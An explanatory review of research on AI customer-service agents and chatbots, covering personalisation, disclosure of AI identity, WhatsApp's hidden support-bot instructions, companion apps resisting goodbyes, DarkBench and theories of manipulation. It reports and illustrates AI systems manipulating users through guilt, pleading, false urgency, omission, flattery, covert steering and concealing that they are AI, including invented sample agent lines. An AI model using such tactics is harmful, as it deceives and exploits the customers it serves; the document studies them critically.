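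Surprisingly, people felt more in control when they had fewer decisions to make. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval wear people out. Five messages seem too few for that, so perhaps people were reassured to see the agent stop at the right moment.

They felt more in control but were no better protected. With full personalisation, 34 of the 50 people whose agent asked only about sensitive messages noticed that it had used private information, compared with 31 of the 50 who approved every message. In the first group, 28 people removed at least one private detail, compared with 30 in the second. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Across all the full-personalisation groups, 37% of people did not notice that the agent had used details they had marked as private minutes earlier.

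Some of this applies to customer service. If Ruth shares an account with her partner, an agent that emails them both about her late payment has made the same kind of mistake, and asking for her approval first could prevent it. But a customer service agent belongs to the company that holds her record, so asking her before it shares her information with a third party doesn't stop the company from using that record against her.

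### Does tailoring make people trust an agent?

Surveys often find that people who consider an AI system more personalised also trust it more. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support, and concluded that personalisation, privacy and a humanlike manner "drive" trust. But they measured everything at a single point in time, so the survey shows that these ratings are correlated, not that one causes another.

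Trust could just as well lead to personalisation, because someone who trusts an agent tells it more about herself, which lets it give her more personal answers. A person who is pleased with an agent may also rate it highly on everything, including how personalised it seems. And the survey covered only active users, so it left out people who had found the agent's personal remarks intrusive and stopped using it.

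An experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers decide who receives personalised answers. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's started afresh each day.

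People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them see the chatbot as more competent or useful, or feel closer to it. All three ratings rose over the five days, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. This points to another way a survey can mislead. Someone who has used an agent for months has probably both come to think better of it and given it more data, so personalisation and trust would go together even if neither affected the other. (The rise over time could partly reflect people getting used to the task, since the experiment had no group that rated the chatbot without using it every day.)

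On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot (memory or questionnaire) said they were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one. The memory chatbot had no stored information about its users yet, so that can't have put them off. Both personalised chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, which may have made the memory chatbot sound presumptuous. The gap later narrowed, especially in the questionnaire group.

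Personalisation may also have had a less visible effect on privacy. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed a number of personal details that rose faster than among the others, although they did not report opening up any more. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of details narrowly missed significance. If it holds up, customers could give a company more and more data without noticing, and privacy questionnaires would not detect it.

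These conversations were about friends and family, and a chatbot's memory could well be more useful in customer service, for example when it recalls that a customer's router is faulty. Still, the two experiments suggest that a company may gain little by showing that it has personal details and can lose trust quickly by misusing them.

### Small talk, sympathy and enthusiasm

Companies can now have their AI agents make small talk with customers, as human shop assistants often do. A warm manner alone made the flood-barrier assistant less persuasive, but customers might still enjoy it. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) tested how small talk affects satisfaction in four experiments with about 390 to 400 people each.

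Participants read a conversation between a customer and an AI sales representative. In the first experiment, satisfaction averaged 4.91 when the representative made small talk and 5.79 when it didn't. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, which was set in an online shop (5.27 with small talk and 5.90 without). People found the small talk unexpected and awkward, which seems to explain at least part of their lower satisfaction. In the third experiment, participants earned ten points that they believed were worth money and could give some to the AI representative, supposedly to influence its development. They gave 5.4 points to the one that made small talk and 6.0 to the one that didn't.

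The fourth experiment compared small talk that was relevant to the purchase with small talk that wasn't. A representative in a coffee-machine shop might ask what coffee the customer likes, or it might mention the flu season. Satisfaction averaged 4.92 with relevant talk and 3.69 with irrelevant talk. Everyone in this experiment read some small talk, so it doesn't show whether relevant talk is better than none. It does suggest that an agent serving Ruth would do better to ask whether she needs a signal on the ward than how her night shift went. All four results may exaggerate the awkwardness, because a conversation can seem stranger to someone reading it than to someone taking part.

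People who do take part sometimes respond well to emotion. UNSW Business School's *How businesses can leverage AI agents (without crossing the line)* describes an experiment in which 600 Americans chatted with "Penny", a financial coach. The researchers varied whether Penny looked human or robotic and whether she spoke in an emotional or a functional style. When they presented her as a servant that carries out tasks, people unexpectedly felt more confident using her if she looked robotic and spoke emotionally. Penny's emotional style was part of the coaching, which may be why it worked better than remarks about the flu.

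Confidence in a financial coach is useful only if the coach's advice is correct. The researchers also found that relying on Penny helped people up to a point, after which the benefits fell. Terrence Chong, one of the researchers, recommends that an agent ask customers to review their goals and choose between a few tailored options, instead of just recommending a product.

*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment on chatbot tone, covered 282 users of an American travel-planning service that runs on OpenAI's models. Users whose chatbot was enthusiastic and used emojis wrote longer messages than those whose chatbot was neutral or had no instructions about tone. The longer messages gave the company more information about these users, but the reason for the extra length is unclear. The users may have been enjoying themselves, or they may have needed more words to get a suitable plan.

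### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

The best-known evidence on telling customers that they are talking to a bot comes from sales calls made before modern language models existed. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, analysed an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received highly structured calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

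The size of that fall gave companies a strong reason not to disclose their chatbots. It also suggests that many customers cared whether they were talking to a person, and that they bought something they would have refused if they had known the seller was a chatbot.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a smaller effect in a later experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, whose voice chatbot called them about jobs. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut response rates by about 11%. Giving it humanlike interjections and filler words offset some of this loss. A driver deciding whether to take a job may care less about who is calling than a customer hearing a sales pitch would, which could explain part of the difference from the earlier experiment. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from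 2022, so the chatbot probably also predates current models.

Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* describes research in which consumers generally could not distinguish replies by ChatGPT-3.5 from those of service employees. They were less satisfied with a healthcare provider's reply when they knew that an AI had written it. Readers expect someone at the company to have read the complaint, and learning that an AI wrote the reply removes that impression even if the words are the same.

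Labelling a chatbot as AI may now tell people very little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure with about 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot about public policy. Some saw a label saying it was an AI, some were told it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw neither correctly said they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw the AI label. Telling people about the chatbot's intent did make it less persuasive.

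Participants in an online study are probably more alert to the possibility that they are dealing with an AI than a customer who answers the phone to a natural-sounding voice. So identity disclosure still matters where people can reasonably mistake the agent for a person. When the agent is clearly an AI, knowing its goal is more useful, although the bookshop and bank experiments showed that this knowledge doesn't reliably protect people.

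Summerfield (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, argues that an AI system should always say that it is an AI when a user asks directly, because this protects people even if a company's website or app does not label it as one. In tests, how often systems did this varied considerably between providers and between text and voice.

The role an operator assigns to a model can make it much less likely to disclose that it is an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, examined 19,200 responses from models playing professional roles. When first asked about their background, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were an AI in 35.4% of cases, compared with only 3.8% for models playing a neurosurgeon. The same models readily disclosed it under neutral instructions. With explicit permission to disclose, models playing a neurosurgeon did so much more often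 while staying in role, so a company can often get honest answers from its agent by changing the system prompt.

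## Chatbots that withhold information or discourage leaving

A company can also use an agent to keep customers from doing something, such as closing an account, complaining or ending a conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of a dark pattern as an interface that changes people's options or information in a way that benefits the designer at the users' expense, whether or not the designer intended it. An example is a large "Subscribe" button next to a tiny cross for declining. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) extends the term to manipulative or deceptive strategies that a language model uses in conversation. A customer in a chat has no menu to look through, so if the agent doesn't mention an option, she may never learn that it exists.

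### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026, WhatsApp's help pages contained hidden instructions for its support chatbot. Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed them in the pages' code on October 8. Redact's founder, Saltman (2026), reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Redact published the findings on October 19, and WIRED covered them the same day.

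One note dealt with people who couldn't delete their accounts. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from the app on their main phone, which is impossible for someone who has lost the phone or the number. According to the visible help page, WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the US. The hidden note contained the same periods, along with instructions that the chatbot must not suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and must not recommend using another phone with an active number. It also contained the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

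Another note applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user brought them up. It was to send people with legal questions to a qualified professional.

The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's European privacy policy includes the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator. The policy also gives users a right to request erasure, but the conflict here is narrower because the note only barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete an account for them.

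WhatsApp told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson added that the company wanted its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". The bug explains how outsiders saw the notes, but not why WhatsApp wrote them. Avoiding legal advice is a reasonable aim, since a chatbot that misreads the GDPR could do harm, and it may well justify most of the note about lawyers. It does not explain the note about deletion well, because that note applied to people who had only lost a phone. Telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp does so in its own policy.

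There is little doubt about the wording of the notes, because the Internet Archive saved copies and WhatsApp acknowledged the instructions. But Redact read only the instructions, not the chatbot's answers, and nobody has shown that the chatbot obeyed them. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, also asks how long the notes were live. Redact saw both from October 8 to 15 and found them gone early on October 18, so they were there for at least a week.

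The total of 102 blocks overstates the problem, because most of them cleared up confusing terms, pointed to the right page or described paid plans. One protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest entering a false age. A few others narrowed the chatbot's answers. For users who had lost their number, one note gave waiting as "the ONLY correct answer", and another barred the chatbot from telling people who had reported someone about any further steps or timeframes.

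According to Rijo, the hidden text was near a piece of code with "LLM" (large language model) in its name. This suggests that the chatbot received the instructions together with the help page, much as other customer agents retrieve company documents before they answer. Instructions stored this way might reach the model only when a customer raises the topic, so a regulator who asked to see only the system prompt could miss them.

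If the chatbot did follow the notes, its users were worse off than readers in the bookshop, where the models that Salvi and colleagues tested described rival books flatly but still showed them.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. To check whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, they first searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did. A goodbye reveals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to respond that a web page seldom gets.

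The researchers then tested six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a preset goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders classified 200 replies from each app. The goodbyes were all simulated, although the paper's abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells".

The coders found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in the replies of Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%) or described physically holding the user back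 (13%). A few ignored the goodbye.

Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues also think it supports their assumption that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may come from the characters. If someone creates a jealous character, it will probably object when the user leaves, whether or not the company wants longer chats.

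To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4 and then send a preset goodbye. The chatbot gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app that ended in one of the same manipulative replies or a plainer neutral one. They then rated how likely they would be to quit the app or criticise it to others.

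| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) | Intention to criticise (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Protests that it's too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
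| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer, and the largest increase was 82 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent. It looks so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost none.

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say were much more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye (about 68 compared with 51 out of 100), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. Anger also played a part in the first experiment. It was associated with more messages but not with more time, which is consistent with people sending short protests. Guilt explained none of the effect, though a single conversation with an unfamiliar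 chatbot may be too brief to produce much guilt.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user wrote again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user was polite about it. One person whose chatbot had "grabbed" them offered to talk again after eight that evening. Another, whose chatbot had pleaded, wrote: "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

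Pleading and grabbing raised the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points, while the promise of one more thing, which held people longest, had no detectable effect on it. Participants stated these intentions after reading one exchange with an app they didn't use. A user who hears the same promise every night may eventually tire of it, and the researchers call for long-term studies. But a company that relied on these results would have little reason to give up its most effective tactic.

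### Does this apply to customer service?

The maker of a companion app sells conversation, so it usually earns more when people stay. A phone company pays for every minute of support and normally wants the chat to end quickly. But when a customer tries to cancel, the phone company's interests become more like the app maker's, because it loses money if she leaves.

Some of these tactics would probably also work in sales and customer service. Appeals to curiosity worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, and people are polite even to chatbots they have no affection for. If Ruth said she was leaving her phone company, "Before you go, I've noticed something on your account" would very likely keep her for another minute. It would also be good service if the agent really had found an overcharge. Guilt should work less well, because few people are attached to a support bot,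 and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that a chatbot's displays of distress will keep people longer the more attached they are to it.

Attachment can make leaving much harder. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion threatened suicide when she wanted to break up with it; another user had modelled the character on a mentally ill figure from a book. A second woman began to doubt her decision to delete the app after a farewell conversation. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how often such things happen.

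The documented cases closest to an AI agent handling a cancellation also come from companion apps. In a November 2025 audit of five popular apps, Rauh and colleagues told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel, and Linky's asked why they would do that. HiWaifu's message was only slightly reproachful and ended with the character walking away. These are single replies, so they don't establish how the apps usually behave. Four of the five apps also gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe, so some users would have met obstacles outside the chat too.

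No study described here tests AI agents that handle cancellations for ordinary companies, so we can't assume that they behave like Nomi. A phone company's retention agent, for example, would probably offer a discount rather than say it was the customer's friend.

Complaints about companion apps go beyond emotional pressure. In app store reviews that Rauh and colleagues collected, users complained of missing prices, paid features that didn't work and subscriptions they couldn't cancel. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, but over privacy. Chen and Hiniker describe a more relevant case from online dating, in which Match Group used "someone likes you" notifications to draw people into paying, and the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation.

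### Six patterns in conversation

Suppose Ruth writes to her phone company because she is thinking of leaving. The table gives an invented line for each of six conversational dark patterns and the circumstances that make that line a dark pattern.

| Pattern | What the agent might write | Why it is a dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Your contract ends next month, so you can switch then." | She can already switch without a fee. |
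| Obstruction | "Before I cancel that, could you tell me more about what went wrong?" | The agent has asked three times and could cancel now. |
| False urgency | "This price disappears when our chat ends." | The same price will be available tomorrow. |
| Guilt | "After six years, I thought we meant more to you." | The agent has no feelings to hurt, and the appeal has nothing to do with her needs. |
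| Flattery | "Someone as well informed as you will see why unlimited makes sense." | The praise takes the place of a reason. |
| Preference presented as neutral advice | "I've compared all our plans, and unlimited suits you best." | The operator ordered the agent to promote that plan to everyone. |

Four of these lines could be honest in other circumstances. A discount may really end tonight, and the unlimited plan may be the best one for her. So a filter that searches for forbidden phrases would miss dark patterns and block useful answers. Guilt and flattery are easier to recognise from the words alone, but they are probably not the most harmful patterns in customer service.

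Omission is the hardest tactic for a customer to detect because the reply looks complete. Asking for a comparison table helps against biased recommendations, but only if the agent includes the better option in the table. *Just Ask for a Table* lists harmful sponsored products as an exception to this defence.

An agent can also present a preference as neutral advice without the company telling it to. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and found that they covertly steered their advice towards their own opinions. Yet the same models could argue either side almost equally well, showing almost no opinion. A company that tested its agent only by asking it to argue both sides would therefore miss the problem. The questions covered topics such as student debt and software design, so it isn't clear whether the models have similar leanings about phone plans.

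### What DarkBench measured

The best-known test of conversational dark patterns is a set of 660 prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave them to 14 models from five companies and had three other language models judge the 9,240 replies. They looked for six behaviours:

- *Brand bias* means favouring the developer's own products, as when Meta's models prefer Llama in a ranking of chatbots.
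- *User retention* means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user.
- *Sycophancy* means reinforcing the user's beliefs at some cost to honesty.
- *Anthropomorphisation* means claiming to be a person or to have human feelings.
- *Harmful generation* means producing dangerous or misleading material.
- *Sneaking* means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

On average, the judges found that 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate was lowest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (30%) and highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B (both 61%). Sneaking was the most common behaviour (79%) and sycophancy the least common (13%). The models differed widely on the two behaviours most closely related to commerce. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of replies and Mistral 7B in 1%, while user retention ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97%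 for Llama 3 70B.

The 48% can't show that dark patterns are common, though later papers cite it as evidence that they are. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary conversations. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models could do much better or worse. The label "user retention" is also misleading, because that category tests for feigned friendship, not whether a model lets people leave. Of the six patterns in Ruth's case, DarkBench covers only flattery and biased advice at all closely. A newer test, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), contains 401 examples of manipulative behaviour in seven categories of harm, paired with safe alternatives.

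*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot users rather than the models themselves. In the study, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of dark patterns. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted dark patterns. Flattery and excessive agreement were especially hard to spot. Participants flagged them only 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with them 77% of the time.

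For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected a dark pattern. These warnings cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not detectably increase flagging. Neither requiring people to write a response to each warning nor briefing them beforehand brought a clear extra benefit. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures also cover only steered recommendations, so they don't show whether the warnings put people off good advice too, which would make them less useful.

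### Why a conversation is harder to inspect

Manipulation is harder for an inspector to document in a chat agent than on a web page. An inspector who finds a misleading button on a page can take a screenshot, and a colleague can usually load the same page to check it. A chat agent writes each reply afresh, based on what the customer has said and what the company knows about them. If an agent tries to make customers feel guilty in one cancellation out of 50, an inspector needs about 150 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This figure holds only if the agent treats the inspector's new account the same way as a customer's six-year-old account.

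Companies may also give agents technical details that an inspector testing them wouldn't think to vary. Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that WhatsApp widened its privacy policy in March 2026 to cover information collected when people contact support, such as app versions and error codes. These details help fix faults, but they could also lead an agent to give two people different answers to the same question.

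A bad reply doesn't show what caused it. Suppose Ruth's agent tells her that she can't complain to anyone outside the company. The operator may have instructed it to say this, as WhatsApp's note came close to doing. Training may have rewarded the model for keeping customers in the chat or for avoiding escalation. Or the search may have failed to find the page on complaints, and the model guessed. The harm to Ruth is the same, but the company would have to change an instruction in the first case, retrain or replace the model in the second, and repair the search in the third.

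Each existing study covers only part of this chain. De Freitas and colleagues collected the companion apps' replies but could not tell whether prompts, training or something else produced them. Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. They suggest that similar scores among one company's models may reflect that company's values, but shared training data would also produce similar scores. In the WhatsApp case, outsiders saw the instructions only because of a bug, and they did not see the answers.

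While the notes were live, an inspector could have posed as a WhatsApp user who had lost a phone, asked the chatbot a hundred times what to do and counted how often it mentioned a regulator. The inspector could then have repeated the test after WhatsApp removed the notes. If WhatsApp had changed nothing else, a difference between the two counts would have been good evidence that the notes changed the answers. An inspector could now learn what the chatbot told locked-out users only from the company's own conversation logs.

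## When persuasion by an agent counts as manipulation

Even an inspector with a company's full logs would need a test to decide which of its sales conversations were manipulative, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what that test should be. One short conversation shows how their answers differ.

Ruth asks her phone company's agent whether her bill will go up when she renews. The agent says it will stay at £22, then adds, "You told us in March that you couldn't cope with a surprise bill this year. A cracked screen costs £240 to fix. With Handset Cover at £9 a month, that's one less thing to lie awake over." Ruth buys the cover.

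Everything the agent wrote is true, but it didn't mention that the customer would have to pay the first £75 of any repair. She also doesn't know that the company keeps £5 of each payment as commission, or that the system prompt instructs the agent to bring up money worries with any customer whose record mentions them, because those customers buy more often. If one phone in five needs a new screen each year, the cover saves the average customer £33 a year in repairs and costs £108.

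The case is hard because a seller can exploit Ruth's worry, but the worry is also relevant to whether she should buy the insurance. Someone without savings has more reason than most people to insure against a £240 bill, but also to avoid wasting £108.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. A manipulated person acts on someone else's plan without realising it. Persuasion, as the paper uses the word, openly offers reasons or incentives. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, but she knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she gave in.

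They illustrate this with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. The friends have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing and weigh it up. In the other, friends who know that she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. These friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink.

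Only secrecy is strictly necessary here. Manipulation works by exploiting a weakness, and targeting an individual makes it more effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) gives a narrower definition of online manipulation, which also requires targeting and exploiting weaknesses in decision-making. Ruth's conversation meets both definitions, but a secret commission alone might meet only the broader one.

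Ruth can see that the agent mentioned her worry, but not why. She will probably assume it did so because the cover would help her, and Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. They discuss a close parallel in which Uber sent drivers messages urging them to keep working until they reached an arbitrary earnings goal. They don't think this was manipulation, because the influence wasn't hidden and involved little targeting. They would worry if Uber secretly tied the goals to drivers' upcoming bills.

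On this account, much open pressure is not manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation happens in plain sight, as when a father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. Klenk also describes a woman who works in online marketing and recognises that advertisers are targeting her with baby products, but finds the ads working on her anyway. Susser and colleagues would answer that people who see the pressure and could resist it have acted on bad reasons. That answer seems unconvincing in the marketer's case, because knowing the method protected her so little.

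Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it. Whether she is wronged then depends partly on how alert she is, and the obvious remedy is to train customers to be suspicious. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Susser and colleagues recommend judging a company's practices by what it tried to conceal and exploit, not by whether they worked on a particular person. An inspector would need that distinction, because a transcript can show what an agent attempted without showing whether it succeeded. When Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods for scoring manipulation and persuasion on their own conversations, the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

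### How much reflection is enough?

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. He doesn't think manipulation has to be hidden. If a cinema warned its audience that a film contained subliminal advertising, the advertising would still be manipulative.

One of the paper's examples closely resembles Handset Cover. After a new rule from the US Federal Reserve, banks used slogans such as "STAY PROTECTED" to get customers to opt in to expensive overdraft programmes. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call this manipulation, because the banks were trying to cause alarm, to their customers' detriment. Describing something as a loss isn't manipulation by itself, because a government that tells people how much money they lose by wasting energy still leaves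 them able to work out whether the claim is right.

The phrase about lying awake offers Ruth relief just when she should be comparing £108 with the odds of a repair. The same offer would be less manipulative if the agent gave the yearly cost and the £75 charge. Sunstein accepts that much everyday advertising is mildly manipulative and does little harm. The ethical objection becomes serious when the manipulator is self-interested and bypasses the person's judgement, and both seem true here.

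Susser and colleagues argue that the word "sufficiently" introduces a value judgement. If the police trick a kidnapper for a good reason, they have presumably engaged his judgement as much as they ought to, so the trick shouldn't count as manipulation, yet Sunstein says it does. In Sunstein's paper, however, the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the trick is justified, which resolves the kidnapper case. But the word is still vague, so a consumer group and the phone company's lawyers could both adopt this definition and disagree about how many facts the agent should have given Ruth.

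Barnhill (2016) raises a different problem: some responses are appropriately made without deliberation, so a manipulator can tamper with them without bypassing any. This matters more for choosing the colour of a phone than for buying insurance, which requires some calculation.

Sunstein has since changed his wording, and in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) he defines manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. "Trickery" brings the definition closer to hidden influence, since it is hard to trick someone who can see exactly what you are doing. Sunstein's recent book *Manipulation* offers two quite different accounts, and he doubts that any single definition covers every case.

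### Whether the seller cares about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A seller manipulates a customer if he wants her to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she may have to do it. So a company could sincerely believe that Handset Cover is good for Ruth and still manipulate her, if it chose the line about lying awake purely because that line sells.

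The test is whether the company would have used the same line even if the line hadn't helped customers see why they might want the cover. Ruth's company would have, since it picked the line for its effect on sales. Another company could send the same message without manipulating anyone, if it had chosen the wording because customers understood the offer better with it.

By this standard, a company that compares its AI agents' system prompts only by sales is careless by design. Klenk also doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not grasp cause and effect. That doubt looks dated now that a model like the bank's chatbot can nearly always work out which of two funds is better. It matters more whether the operator lets the model explain why.

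The obvious objection is that most selling would then be manipulation. Klenk accepts this but argues that manipulation isn't always wrong, as when parents steer small children who can't yet follow the reasons. This is consistent, but we then need a further theory to decide whether the company wronged Ruth. A regulator would also have to find out why the company chose its wording, though it might well learn that from records of the company's sales tests.

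### When every customer is vulnerable

A vulnerable customer usually means someone like a child or a person in debt. Digital vulnerability extends the term to everyone who deals with a company that knows far more about them than they know about it, and that designs the setting in which they choose.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) call this imbalance digital asymmetry in *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief arguing for an ambitious new EU consumer law. They think rules about whether a company distorted a single decision miss the larger problem, because a service can wear people down and shift their goals over time. They would treat exploiting the imbalance as a breach of the professional standards traders must meet. If there were signs of an unfair practice, the trader would have to explain it and hand over the relevant evidence.

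The company has six years of Ruth's records and knows which sentences worked on thousands of other customers, while she sees only one chat. On this view, it hardly matters whether she felt anxious that day. The company wrongs her by using its advantage against her, but it would do nothing wrong if it used the same records to tell her she didn't need the cover.

If everyone is vulnerable, however, the term "vulnerable" no longer identifies the people who most need protection. Every company with a customer database has some advantage too, so we would still need a test for when it exploits that advantage. Susser and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing weaknesses everyone shares from those that come from a person's social position or individual circumstances. A law could protect everyone and still treat targeting people in debt as worse.

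The experiments on tailoring also complicate the idea, because an agent's hidden goal mattered much more than its data about the customer. So the imbalance that hurts Ruth most is probably the company's control over the instructions and options, rather than its knowledge of her.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these writers discusses Ruth's conversation, so the table applies their accounts to it and to four variations.

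| Change to the conversation | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Carelessness about reasons | Digital vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Manipulative | Fairly manipulative | Manipulative | Exploitative |
| The agent discloses the commission | Still manipulative, because the order about money worries stays secret | Slightly less manipulative | No change | Little change |
| The cover is a good buy | No change | Still manipulative, but easier to justify | No change | Less clearly exploitative |
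| The agent never uses her worry | Probably not manipulative | Depends on the facts it gives | Manipulative if the company chose the pitch only because it sells | Less clearly exploitative |
| Ruth later approves of the purchase | No change | Some evidence that it wasn't manipulative | No change | No change |

Sunstein points out that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that she ends up enjoying a great deal. Whether the product is good affects how much harm the seller did, and perhaps whether we should excuse him, but not whether he manipulated the buyer.

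The accounts differ most clearly when the agent does not use Ruth's worry. If it offers every customer the cover in the same plain words, hardly anything is hidden and Ruth can think it over, but on Klenk's account the company may still be manipulating her. If the agent presented that same offer as the result of an impartial comparison, the influence would be hidden again, even though the agent used no personal data.

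Shen and colleagues propose judging how bad manipulation is by the person's vulnerability, the imbalance of power and how easily she can reverse the decision. By that standard, manipulating Ruth into buying cover is much less serious if she can cancel it tomorrow than if it ties her in for two years.

### In defence of the sales pitch

Human sellers adapt to their customers all the time. A shop assistant who sees a customer counting her coins shows her the cheaper phones, and most people would call that tact. Expectations matter as well. Everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars, and Sunstein thinks this makes some manipulation in advertising tolerable, though not every kind. Competition can also limit the damage, because a company that sells bad cover may lose customers to one that sells good cover. (Sunstein doubts that this works in every market, since customers often lack information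 and make predictable mistakes.)

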